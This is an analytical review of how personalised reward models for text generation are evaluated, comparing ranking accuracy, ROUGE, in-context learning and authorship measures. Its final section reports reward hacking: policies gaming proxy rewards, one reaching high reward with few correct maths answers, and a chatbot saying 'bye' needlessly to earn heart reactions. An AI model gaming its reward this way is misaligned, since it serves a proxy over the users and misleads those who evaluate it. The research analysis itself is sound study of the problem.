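The global reward model ranked 85.0% of the pairs correctly and LoRe 65.6%, but the titles they guided had almost the same ROUGE-1 scores, 45.96 and 45.97. PReF ranked pairs hardly better than chance, yet its titles scored within 0.2 points of the best guided ones. Global guidance and LoRe both beat the unpersonalised policy by about half a point. In-context learning with retrieved examples scored almost 3 points higher than either, or about one more matching word in every three or four titles.

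Policy accuracy, which measures how often the score used in decoding ranks the same pairs correctly, was no better as a guide. The token-averaged global model (Global RM-v2 in the paper) had the highest policy accuracy of the guided methods, but its titles scored second worst, more than 6 points below the unpersonalised policy's.

Across the four policies, Kendall's τ with ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.15 to −0.11 for ranking accuracy and from −0.16 to −0.02 for policy accuracy. It ranged from −0.19 to −0.03 for a third measure, how often a reward model preferred its own guided title to an unguided one. Rezk and colleagues call this a "complete decoupling" of ranking from generation. They suggest that reward hacking explains the negative signs, but the values are too small to show that. With nine methods, τ would have to reach about 0.56 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and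 the averages in the table give a τ of 0.03.

### In-context learning needs a large enough policy

The advantage of in-context learning disappears with the smaller policies. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Policy | No personalisation | Global | LoRe | In-context, random | In-context, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.32 | 41.37 | 41.40 | 38.17 | 39.95 |
| 1.5B | 43.83 | 45.47 | 45.47 | 43.09 | 43.96 |
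| 3B | 44.86 | 45.14 | 45.14 | 45.63 | 46.82 |
| 7B | 45.46 | 45.96 | 45.97 | 47.42 | 48.90 |

With the 0.5B policy, random examples made the titles 2 points worse than using no examples, and retrieved examples made them slightly worse. But retrieved examples improved the other two measures, raising ROUGE-L from 34.77 to 35.62, close to LoRe's 35.86, and BERTScore from 67.70 to 68.21. Very small models may be poor at using long prompts. The larger models kept improving when Rezk and colleagues added more than eight examples.

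The comparison at 7B also puts the reward models at a disadvantage, because they had only 0.5 billion parameters whatever the size of the policy. In-context learning uses the whole policy to interpret the examples, so it benefits from a bigger policy. A bigger reward model might have narrowed the gap, but it would have used more compute per token. For a developer who has to use a very small model, the relevant results are those at 0.5B, which favour reward guidance by about 1.5 points.

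### A reward model can rank the pairs without knowing the user

Rezk and colleagues took the rejected titles from similar papers so that the two titles in a pair would differ in style more than in subject. But the rejected title still belongs to another paper. If the alternative to Ana's title is "Sparse Feedback for Robot Navigation", a reward model can reject it because Ana's abstract never mentions robots, even if the model has learned nothing about how Ana likes to write titles.

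This would explain why the three global models ranked 84% to 85% of the pairs correctly without any information about the user. Apart from LoRe-Alt, the personalised models ranked only 44% to 67% correctly. Rezk and colleagues don't discuss this shortcut, although they removed a similar one created by machine-written titles. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *CARD* that contrasting a user's text with random alternatives tends to mix topic with style. Choosing similar papers reduces the problem, but the global models' high scores suggest that much of it remains.

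If so, ranking accuracy on Pref-LaMP mostly measures whether a reward model can match a title to its abstract. That ability helps little during generation, because the policy has read the abstract and nearly all its likely titles are about the right subject. Only the wording remains to be decided. A reward model could be excellent at matching titles to abstracts and useless for choosing the wording, which would explain the weak relationship between ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1. That relationship would then be little evidence about a reward model that was good at ranking titles by Ana's taste. A better test would pair Ana's title with one that another researcher wrote for the same abstract.

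### Most of the reward models may have left the titles unchanged

With the 1.5B policy, the global model, LoRe and MPU-Avg all scored 45.47 in ROUGE-1 and 39.45 in ROUGE-L, although their ranking accuracies were 85%, 66% and 67%. They probably produced nearly the same titles, since different titles would be very unlikely to have the same averages to two decimal places. LoRe's results across training runs also suggest this, because the standard deviation was 7.9 points for ranking accuracy but only 0.03 for ROUGE-1 with this policy.

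Some of the low averages seem to come from single failed runs. With the 1.5B policy, LoRe-Alt averaged 38.55, with a standard deviation of 11.99. If Rezk and colleagues trained it three times, two runs at 45.47 and one at 24.71 would give these figures. The same calculation for the 7B policy gives two runs at 45.93 and one at 31.35. The higher scores for both policies are in line with the other methods.

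The order of the methods by ROUGE-1 may therefore depend mainly on which of them had a bad run, and otherwise on differences of a few hundredths of a point. Kendall's τ weights these differences equally, so the gap between LoRe and the global model (0.01) counts as much as the gap between LoRe and VPL (8.4). No measure of reward-model quality could be expected to predict an order determined this way.

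The choice of guidance weight λ could have caused this, since a small λ leaves most tokens to the policy. For Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues chose the λ with the best harmonic mean of ROUGE-1, policy accuracy and inverse perplexity, their measure of coherence. If strong guidance makes the titles less fluent or less like the author's, this procedure will pick a small λ. As λ approaches zero, the titles become the same for every reward model. Policy accuracy can still vary, because many small rewards add up over a whole title and can determine which of two closely scored titles ranks higher.

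However, the guided titles scored higher than the unpersonalised ones, by 0.5 points at 7B and 1.6 at 1.5B. The guided decoder may have differed from the unguided one in some other setting, such as how it picked among likely tokens, or very different reward models may all have made the same general improvement, for example to the length of the titles. Running the guided decoder with λ = 0 would show which explanation is right.

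Tuning λ partly on ROUGE-1 should have helped the guided methods, since ROUGE-1 is one of the scores they were later judged by, so it can't explain why in-context learning beat them. But it could have contributed to the negative correlations. For a given reward model, a larger λ tends to raise policy accuracy and, beyond some point, to make the text worse. If tuning gave one method a larger λ than the others, that method would have both a high policy accuracy and a low ROUGE-1, as the token-averaged global model does. With the 0.5B policy, this model's ROUGE-1 was 8.9 points below the unpersonalised score, while its BERTScore was only 0.2 points lower. Its titles probably differed from the unpersonalised ones a lot in wording or length but not much in meaning.

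In this experiment, picking a reward model for its ranking accuracy would not have improved the generated titles, and might have led a developer to pick LoRe-Alt. The experiment does not show whether a more accurate reward model would help in a system where the reward is strong enough to change the text.

### What the examples in the prompt teach

In-context learning may work partly for reasons unrelated to the individual author. Eight earlier papers show the policy what Ana's titles are like, but also what titles in her field look like and roughly how long they should be. Retrieved papers have a further advantage because they are on similar subjects and may contain words that Ana will use again. In the 7B results, random examples from the author's own work added 2.0 points to the unpersonalised score, and choosing the most similar ones added another 1.5.

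Testing with examples from other researchers would help separate these effects. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, made this comparison on six LaMP tasks, mainly with Flan-T5-base, a small, older model. They put a single example in the prompt and varied whose it was. A similar example from another user improved results on two tasks, including LaMP-5, which covers paper titles, and worsened them on the other four. The user's own examples helped more on most tasks, and retrieving the most relevant of them worked best on almost all. So some of the benefit on paper titles is generic, but probably not all of it.

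On LaMP-5, giving the model only the user's earlier titles worked better than giving it the titles with their abstracts, and pairing the titles with the wrong abstracts did not consistently make the results worse. The model seems to learn mostly from how the user writes, or at least from which words the user favours, and much less from how each abstract relates to its title.

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise version of the test. It replaces one of the user's records in the prompt with records from other users that match it in topic, length and relevance to the new request, then compares how much each record raises the log-probability of what the user wrote. If one of Ana's earlier papers raises the average log-probability per token of her real title by 0.30, and matching papers by other researchers raise it by 0.22, only 0.08 of the gain is specific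 to Ana. The paper uses this difference to train a system that chooses which records to include, but the same calculation could measure how much of the in-context gain on Pref-LaMP is personal.

### Picking one of many finished titles

Best-of-N works even when the rewards are small. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) tested it on LaMP-5 and four other writing tasks. A 4-billion-parameter policy, prompted with examples from the user's history, wrote up to 30 candidates for each request, and a reward model picked one. They scored the chosen text by the average of its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L against what the user wrote. They trained the reward models on the ROUGE scores of earlier candidates rather than on preference pairs.

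On LaMP-5, a global reward model did no better than picking a title at random. For 46% of the papers, its scores correlated negatively with ROUGE across the candidate titles, so it tended to favour the worse ones. On Pref-LaMP, a different global model told the right title from another paper's title 85% of the time. The results are consistent with the idea that matching a title to its abstract is much easier than choosing between several titles for the same paper.

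Separate reward models for each user also did badly on some tasks, because for some users they gave almost every candidate the same score. Zhang and He fixed this by training each model to predict its own uncertainty, so that examples it fit poorly had less influence. With 30 candidates, these models achieved between 51% and 84% of the possible improvement, depending on the task. The possible improvement is the difference in ROUGE between a random candidate and the one with the highest ROUGE.

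A personalised reward model can therefore bring a policy's output closer to what users write, even when the policy already has examples in its prompt. However, the conditions were favourable, because the models learned to predict the measure that the researchers later used to score them, and the LaMP-5 users were the 30 with the longest histories.

Zhang and He also give a formula for how the result depends on the reward model:

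U(N) ≈ μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N).

U is the expected true score of the selected text, μ and σ are the mean and spread of the candidates' true scores, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true scores. Perfect selection has ρ = 1, so ρ is roughly the share of the possible improvement that a reward model achieves. After correcting for the users and prompts on which a model fails, the average ρ over the five tasks was 0.20 for the global models, 0.19 for the ordinary per-user models and 0.61 for the ones that predict their uncertainty.

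The predicted scores were off by 1.7% to 4.4% on average. The error is much larger relative to the gain from selection, because most of the score is μ, which a random choice would also get. If selection raises ROUGE from 40 to 44, an error of 3% is 1.3 points, or about a third of the gain. The formula still correctly separates the one useful type of reward model from the two poor ones. Unlike Pref-LaMP's ranking accuracy, the measure it uses is taken on the policy's own candidates.

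### CARD and the case for reward guidance

CARD, the system that Song and colleagues propose, also steers its output during decoding, and it does at least as well as retrieved examples on most tasks. It first groups users whose histories are similar and trains an adapter for each group on the members' own texts. It then makes preference pairs from what a user wrote and what the group's adapter generates for the same prompt. From these pairs, it learns a vector of 128 numbers for the user with the Bradley-Terry loss. During generation, this vector raises or lowers the scores of the most likely next tokens, which Song and colleagues interpret as reward-guided decoding. (Bu, Jung and colleagues, in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, likewise apply reward-guided decoding after fine-tuning on the user's data.)

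These are some of the ROUGE-1 scores with an eight-billion-parameter policy, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | Paper titles (LaMP-5) | News headlines (LaMP-4) | Tweet paraphrases (LaMP-7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 42.5 | 14.6 | 49.7 |
| Retrieved examples, keyword search | 45.6 | 16.6 | 50.0 |
| Retrieved examples, search by meaning | 44.8 | 17.8 | 50.6 |
| PAD | 44.2 | 15.8 | 50.2 |
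| CARD without the user vector | 42.8 | 14.8 | 49.8 |
| CARD without the group adapters | 44.9 | 20.7 | 50.7 |
| CARD | 45.9 | 21.8 | 52.1 |

PAD is an earlier method of reward-guided decoding that works from a written description of the user. On paper titles, it beat the unpersonalised policy but not the retrieved examples, the same pattern that Rezk and colleagues found with their larger policies. CARD beat the better of the two retrieval methods on titles by 0.3 points in ROUGE-1 and 1.5 in ROUGE-L. On headlines, it led by 4 points in ROUGE-1.

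Song and colleagues report no ranking accuracy for CARD, so their results can't show whether a more accurate reward model would have led to better titles. CARD's gains are therefore compatible with the finding that ranking accuracy failed to predict ROUGE on Pref-LaMP, but they do count against Rezk and colleagues' broader advice to use examples in the prompt instead of reward models. Without the user vector, CARD's headline score drops from 21.8 to 14.8, so the guidance clearly changes the text in this system.

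The choice of pairs may make the difference. In CARD, both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so subject matter can't reveal which one the user wrote. The rejected text is also the policy's own output, so training targets exactly the differences that guidance has to correct. However, these pairs bring back the shortcut that Rezk and colleagues avoided, because one text is always human and the other machine-written. The part of the correction that all users share could learn how people's headlines generally differ from the model's. Song and colleagues' comparison can't rule this out, since removing the user vector removes the whole correction. Guiding one user's headlines with another user's vector would show how much of the gain depends on having the right user's vector.

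It is also unclear whether CARD works without examples in the prompt. Song and colleagues list this as an advantage, but their formal description inserts the user's history into the prompt. The scores also depend heavily on the settings. On paper titles, a vector of 32 numbers scored 40.2, worse than no personalisation, while 64 numbers scored 44.6 and 128 scored 45.9. LaMP's official test set is not public, so Song and colleagues tested on the validation set, and they adopted the vector size that scored best there. That choice alone could easily account for the 0.3-point lead over retrieved titles.

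## What resemblance to a user's own text can and cannot show

Pref-LaMP and the other tests on LaMP treat what a user wrote as the right answer. That makes sense if the system is meant to write what the user would have written, but much less sense if it is meant to write something for the user to read.

### Writing as the user and writing for the user

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to draft an email turning down an invitation. She will send it under her own name, so she probably wants it to sound like her, and an email she wrote herself is a good example to follow. If she asks how mortgages work, she wants an explanation she couldn't have written, and a system that imitated her perfectly would also reproduce her misunderstandings. Her own messages may be short and full of abbreviations, but she may not want to read about mortgages in that style.

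Choices between chatbot answers, as in PRISM, are evidence of what people like to receive, which may differ from how they write. This difference affects any comparison between ranking accuracy and behavioural fidelity, because a reward model trained on such choices might correctly reflect a user's preferences even if it failed to make a policy write like the user. Pref-LaMP avoids this mismatch because its chosen titles are the ones users wrote themselves, but its results then apply only to imitation.

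Even when a user wants a draft in their own name, its measured similarity to their writing can differ from how well they think it captures their style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 81 participants, who wrote some texts alone and edited a language model's drafts for others, on tasks such as wedding vows and apology letters. An automatic measure of how close each edited text was in style to the participant's unaided writing had a correlation of only 0.24 with the participant's rating of how well the text captured their style. By the automatic measure, the edited texts were closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. Participants, however, thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft in future than write unaided.

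Some of the disagreement may come from weak measurement. Each participant's reference texts were for different tasks from the edited texts, and the participants weren't going to send the letters. But Baumler and colleagues found that nonstandard edits, including possible typos, made a text measurably more like the participant's own writing, even though a user might well prefer a draft without typos.

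*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that even using relevant facts about a person doesn't guarantee a better answer to their question. In the study, 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that drew on their personal details 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9% of the time.

### One reference, many good answers

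Ana titled her paper "When Short Summaries Win: Ranking from Sparse Feedback", but she might have been just as happy with "Learning Who Prefers Brevity with Few Comparisons". That alternative shares no words with her title, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0. "When Long Summaries Win: Ranking from Sparse Feedback" contradicts her finding, but it scores 88 because it shares seven of the eight words in her title.

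Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, make this objection to BERTScore as well as ROUGE. BERTScore credits synonyms but still penalises a title that emphasises a different, equally good aspect of the paper.

Averaging over many prompts only partly corrects for the credit that acceptable outputs lose when they differ from the user's text. If two systems are equally likely to produce an acceptable alternative, they lose roughly the same credit and the comparison between them is still fair. But a system that writes more varied text than the other will have a lower average, even if users like its output just as much. Collecting several acceptable texts for each prompt and scoring the output against the nearest would reduce the problem, but it requires more work from each user.

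### The noise ceiling

People also do not always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

This limits the ranking accuracy that any reward model can reach. Suppose Ana picks the response she really prefers with probability q, independently each time. Her two choices agree with probability

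q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 68% when q = 0.8. A reward model that always knew her real preference would therefore match her recorded choices 80% of the time. If some pairs are harder for her than others, the ceiling lies somewhere between 68% and 80%. The 68% itself has a margin of error of about 11 points, so these figures are rough. The pairs also came from a selection with large differences between the responses, and people may be less consistent about ordinary pairs. Still, a personalised reward model with an accuracy of 75% could be much closer to perfect than it looks.

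For ratings, Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that a model's predictions can be expected to have with people's scores:

ceiling = √(Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y)).

The ceiling is the correlation between Y, an item's average rating, and Ŷ, the rating a perfect predictor would give it. If the ratings have a variance of 1 and 0.36 of that is noise, the ceiling is √0.64 = 0.8. The square of the ceiling, here 0.64, estimates the correlation between two separate rounds of rating. Cumlin tested this by splitting the ratings in each of four datasets in half, and the estimates were mostly close to the actual correlations. A model of speech quality had a correlation of only 0.39 with listeners' ratings of clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling for those clips was 0.70, so noisy ratings explained only part of the shortfall.

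The ratings in Cumlin's datasets are averaged over different people, and their disagreements count as noise. A personalised system should learn those disagreements. Estimating a ceiling for Ana would require her to rate the same items repeatedly. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each, which would mean at least 150 ratings from Ana, who might remember her earlier ones.

A second text by the same user is a useful reference point for a similarity score, but a system can score higher. Suppose that for one prompt Ana would write text A half the time, and B or C a quarter of the time each. Two attempts by Ana would match with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5%, while a system that always wrote A would match her 50% of the time. LaMP has only one text per prompt, so it can't provide this reference point.

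A high ceiling doesn't show that a score measures the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) analysed 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. Each group's average ratings were reliable (0.71 or higher, where 1 means no noise), but the two groups' ratings correlated at just 0.01 to 0.07. Similarly, Ana might write very consistently and still not want to receive text in her own style.

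### Measuring style instead of wording

Authorship verification, a task from forensic linguistics, asks whether two texts have the same author. One common tool, LUAR, is a neural network trained on Reddit posts to turn texts by the same author into similar vectors. Any of Ana's texts can then serve as a reference, whatever prompt it answered, which avoids much of the single-reference problem.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) points out the further advantage that researchers can measure how similar two texts usually are when one person wrote both and when different people did, and see where generated text falls on that scale. LUAR is more reliable with more text. It rated a same-author pair as more similar than a different-author pair 76% of the time with single blog posts, and 96% of the time with five posts combined. *Evaluating Style-Personalized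 Text Generation* (2025) proposes checking any measure, including ROUGE, in a similar way, by comparing a text with two others, only one of them by the same author, and seeing how often the same-author text scores higher.

Language models are poor at imitating ordinary people by this kind of measure. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style and used LUAR to measure the distance between the new reviews and the originals. They counted two texts as having the same author if the distance was below 0.265.

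| Text compared with a person's reviews | Average distance | Counted as the same author |
|---|---|---|
| Another review by the same person | 0.197 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| A review by someone else | 0.371 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | above 0.43 | 0% to 1.5% |

Gemini's lead came at least partly from copying. In 200 reviews written with a simple prompt, it repeated 743 sentences word for word from the examples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the two halves of each person's reviews, they found only 58 such repetitions. Gemini still repeated 690 sentences under a second prompt with an instruction not to copy. The models tested all date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

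Models also seem to imitate a writer better in some kinds of text than in others. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six older models a summary of a text and five examples of its author's writing. A verification model then judged whether the generated text and the original had the same author. The researchers repeated the test without examples on four of the six models.

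| Kind of text | Judged same author, five examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The models' almost perfect scores for journalists in the first column reflect very little imitation, because the models did nearly as well without having seen anything the journalist had written. The verification model was probably responding to subject matter, which the summary had supplied, or to a style that journalists share. Examples of the author's writing made more difference for blogs, where the results were worst.

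*PersonalBench* (2026) separates two reasons for the poor results on blogs. Using LUAR with five posts combined, the average similarity was 0.756 between texts by the same blogger and 0.626 between texts by different bloggers. Text from a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 0.50 against the target's writing however the researchers personalised it, so it was less like the target's writing than another blogger's posts were. The model's text was still closer to the target (0.497) than to the wrong author (0.459). This gap of 0.038 is 29% of the 0.130 gap between same-author and different-author pairs. The model had learned to imitate the individual to some extent, but its text was still unlike human writing in general.

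Other measures make the same abilities look better. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase tweets using each person's earlier tweets. Two LLM judges preferred its versions to the person's own 49.7% of the time. Tweets are short and full of visible habits such as slang, which may be easier to copy than the features LUAR detects. LUAR may also react to traces of machine writing that few readers notice or mind, which would fit what Baumler and colleagues found.

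### Controls that make a score informative

A similarity score means little until there is something to compare it with. Suppose a researcher personalises a policy with examples of Ana's work emails, and gets these invented scores:

| Source of the email | ROUGE-1 against Ana's email |
|---|---|
| Policy with no examples | 30 |
| Policy with Ana's past emails | 36 |
| Policy with Ben's past emails | 36 |
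| Ana's most similar past email, copied unchanged | 33 |
| A second email by Ana for the same prompt | 48 |

Ana's examples seem to add 6 points, but Ben's add just as much. Perhaps everyone at their company writes three-line emails, while the policy writes three paragraphs by default. The policy would then have learned the company's habits from the examples, and nothing specific to Ana. If Ben's emails had raised the score by only 1 point, to 31, then 5 of Ana's 6 points would have depended on whose emails were used.

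The copied email shows how much reused wording can raise the score without answering the prompt. It scores 3 points more than the unpersonalised policy, even though it might give the wrong date and address the wrong person. If it had scored 36, the researcher would have had no evidence that the personalised policy did more than reuse phrases. Ana's second email shows what she herself would typically score. The personalised policy has covered 6 of the 18 points between its default and that score, although none of the 6 is specific to her.

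Real datasets show the same effect. Song and colleagues note that even randomly retrieved examples can improve on an unpersonalised prompt. Liu and colleagues ran their test, which uses matched records from other users, on six LaMP tasks, three of them writing tasks. The matched records kept 99.1% of the overall quality. The gain per token in the log-probability of what the user wrote fell from 0.041 to 0.024, so more than half of the original gain was not specific to the user. Swapping the whole profile for another person's cut the gain to 0.005 but kept 98% of the quality.

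The choice of the other user matters too. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested several substitutes on a LaMP task in which a model categorises news articles and the history consists of a journalist's earlier articles.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
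| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Using the user's own history scored 10.1 points higher than using a random user's, but only 2.3 points higher than a model that never had histories and 0.9 points higher than using matched articles. A random user's history was worse than none, so most of the 10.1-point gap arose because misleading information lowered the score. A study that compared only against a random user's history would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. For users who were not in the training data, the advantage over a similar user's history was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

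This task depends more on topic than on personality, since a journalist who usually covers politics will probably do so again. Writing tasks may leave more room for individual differences. A closely matched control can also be too strict, as Romanova and colleagues acknowledge, because similar users may share real preferences. If Ben's emails work as well for Ana as her own, she is no worse off, but the researcher can't claim that the system has learned what is particular to her.

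### What the writers were trying to do

Most datasets of user-written text contain things that people wrote for others to read.

| Dataset | What users wrote | What they were trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| LaMP | Paper titles, headlines, tweets | Attract readers, talk to followers |
| LongLaMP | Emails, abstracts, reviews, posts on a topic | Deal with colleagues, report research, share opinions |
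| Amazon reviews | Reviews of about 700 words | Advise other buyers |
| Reddit and blogs | Posts | Join a discussion, tell readers about their lives |
| LaMP-QA | Questions, with explanations of what they needed | Get help |

The first four are suitable for testing whether a system can write in someone's name, but they are weak evidence of what that person would like to read. A person who writes rambling product reviews may prefer to read short ones.

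Writing tasks differ in how much room they leave for personal style. The content of a research abstract largely determines its wording. On LongLaMP's abstracts, *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) reports a ROUGE-L of 20.56 without personalisation and 20.60 with its own method, while the four other personalised methods scored slightly below 20.56. Differences this small are hardly enough to distinguish a good method from a bad one.

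In one set of comparisons in *LongLaMP* (2024), personalisation raised ROUGE-L by 121% for emails, compared with average gains of 5% for abstracts, 4% for posts on a topic and less than 1% for reviews. People often reuse greetings, signatures and whole paragraphs in emails, so some of this gain could come from copying. Scoring a retrieved email, unchanged, in place of the model's output would show how much.

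LaMP-QA, the dataset behind *Personalized RewardBench*, uses rubrics to check whether an answer covers what the asker wanted to know, so resemblance to the user's writing doesn't matter. This is much closer to measuring what a user would like to receive. But the askers' explanations are mainly about content, so they give little evidence of whether the person wanted a short or long answer, or a friendly or formal tone. The askers also wrote these explanations before the generated answers existed, so the explanations can't show whether the askers would have liked any of those answers. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), a survey of the field, takes the view that only the user can judge this accurately.

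## Reward hacking and outputs scored by their own reward model

Some evaluations of generated text need no new user data. The policy answers each prompt twice, once with steering from a reward model and once without, and the same reward model scores both answers. The self-scored win rate is the share of prompts on which the steered answer scores higher. Rezk and colleagues write that earlier work on reward-guided decoding, including *ARGS*, evaluated outputs with the same reward model that steered them, and they call this circular.

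### A useless reward model can win 94% of the time

Suppose a reward model gives every summary a random score, and Ana receives the best of 16 by that score. A researcher then uses the same reward model to compare Ana's summary with a 17th, unsteered summary from the policy. The 17th has the highest score only one time in 17, so Ana's summary wins 94% of the comparisons. With best-of-1,000, it wins 99.9%. Ana would like these summaries no better than ones picked at random.

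A reward model that predicted Ana's taste perfectly would also give a 94% win rate. Unless there are ties, the self-scored win rate of best-of-N depends only on N, so it is the same for a perfect reward model and a useless one. In reward-guided decoding, the rate depends on the weight λ and on how well the scores of unfinished text predict the final score, but it still shows only whether the decoder raised the reward.

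Ranking accuracy doesn't have this problem. It compares the reward model's preferences with Ana's own choices in held-out pairs, and the reward model had no part in writing either response, so its preferences can be wrong. The random reward model would be wrong half the time. The weakness of ranking accuracy, as Liu and colleagues note, is that the responses in the pairs may differ from those an optimised policy would write.

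### Near-perfect scores on Pref-LaMP

Rezk and colleagues calculated self-scored win rates for the paper titles in Pref-LaMP. The table shows the rates for the 7B policy alongside the change in ROUGE-1, compared with titles from the same policy without guidance.

| Reward model | Self-scored win rate (%) | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 99.9 | +0.50 |
| GenARM | 99.8 | −0.29 |
| LoRe-Alt | 96.3 | −4.39 |
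| Global, averaged over tokens | 84.4 | −6.55 |
| LoRe | 73.7 | +0.51 |
| MPU-Avg | 69.9 | +0.46 |
| MPU | 61.5 | +0.10 |
| PReF | 55.5 | +0.36 |
| VPL | 48.4 | −7.89 |

The global reward model scored the titles it guided higher than the unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, although the guided titles were only half a point closer to the authors' own. GenARM scored its guided titles higher in 100% of cases with the three smaller policies. With the 3B policy, GenARM's titles were 1.6 points further from the authors' own than the unguided titles were.

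The global model and LoRe probably produced nearly the same titles, yet one has a win rate of 99.9% and the other 73.7%. Most of that difference must come from the two judges.

Rezk and colleagues describe the high rates as severe reward hacking. That description best fits the token-averaged global model, which scored its titles highly even as they became much less like the authors' own. A milder explanation is possible for the ordinary global model. If the guided titles differed slightly but consistently from the unguided ones, for example in punctuation, a reward model that favoured the difference would score the guided titles higher almost every time, with little effect on ROUGE. Authors might even prefer the guided titles too.

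VPL's self-scored win rate stayed between 48% and 51% for all four policies. On average, guidance did not raise even VPL's own reward, so hacking can't be the main reason for its poor titles. Developers can use a self-scored win rate to find this kind of failure, because a rate near 50% means the decoder isn't optimising the reward. They can't tell from a high rate whether the user benefits.

### How true quality rises and then falls

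Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the usual way of measuring reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

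Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting version. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold reward then gains 0.90 at N = 16 and reaches its peak of 1.00 at about N = 148. At N = 60,000 the gain is down to 0.66. The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout, so a researcher who looked only at that would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

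They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In their PPO runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

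Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO-type methods well, with GPT-4's win rates as the ground truth. Lacking a reward model therefore does not protect P-DPO.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition mathematics with reward models that score each step of the reasoning. The policies reached near-perfect rewards, above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of their answers were correct.

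### "Bye" in a deployed chatbot

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment on Meta AI, a widely used chatbot. Users can attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a response, and do so for about 0.1% of responses. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses to predict these reactions. They then trained the chatbot's policy to increase predicted Love reactions, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million live prompts each.

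| Weight on predicted Love | Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye at every turn.

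Real users gave the reactions, so this evaluation was not circular, and the 28% gain was real. Little of that gain can have come from messages containing "bye". If they receive hearts at twice the usual rate of 0.1%, the extra 2.1% of such messages would add about 0.002 percentage points to the Love rate, which rose by 0.028 points. Han and colleagues found that the tone also became more cheerful, and that reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It is unclear whether users were better served, because a heart is only a sign of satisfaction and the helpfulness score fell.

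The reward model had looked excellent beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But nobody had optimised those versions for Love, so the test did not reveal the problem with "bye".

### Do few choices per user make hacking easier?

The Love model learned from a million examples shared by all users, whereas a personalised reward model may have a dozen from its user. Cai and colleagues argue that this can make reward hacking worse, because a reward learned from a few narrow choices is more likely to rely on a shortcut. They did not test this and measured only ranking accuracy.

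In a small sample, a feature that doesn't matter to the user can match their choices by chance. Suppose the two responses in each of Ana's pairs differ in 20 ways that don't matter to her, such as which one contains a list. With five pairs, there is a 47% chance that at least one of these features appears in every response she chose. If that feature is lists, the reward model may reward them, and the policy will then put lists everywhere. With 14 pairs the chance falls to 0.1%, although a feature that matches most of her choices could also mislead the reward model.

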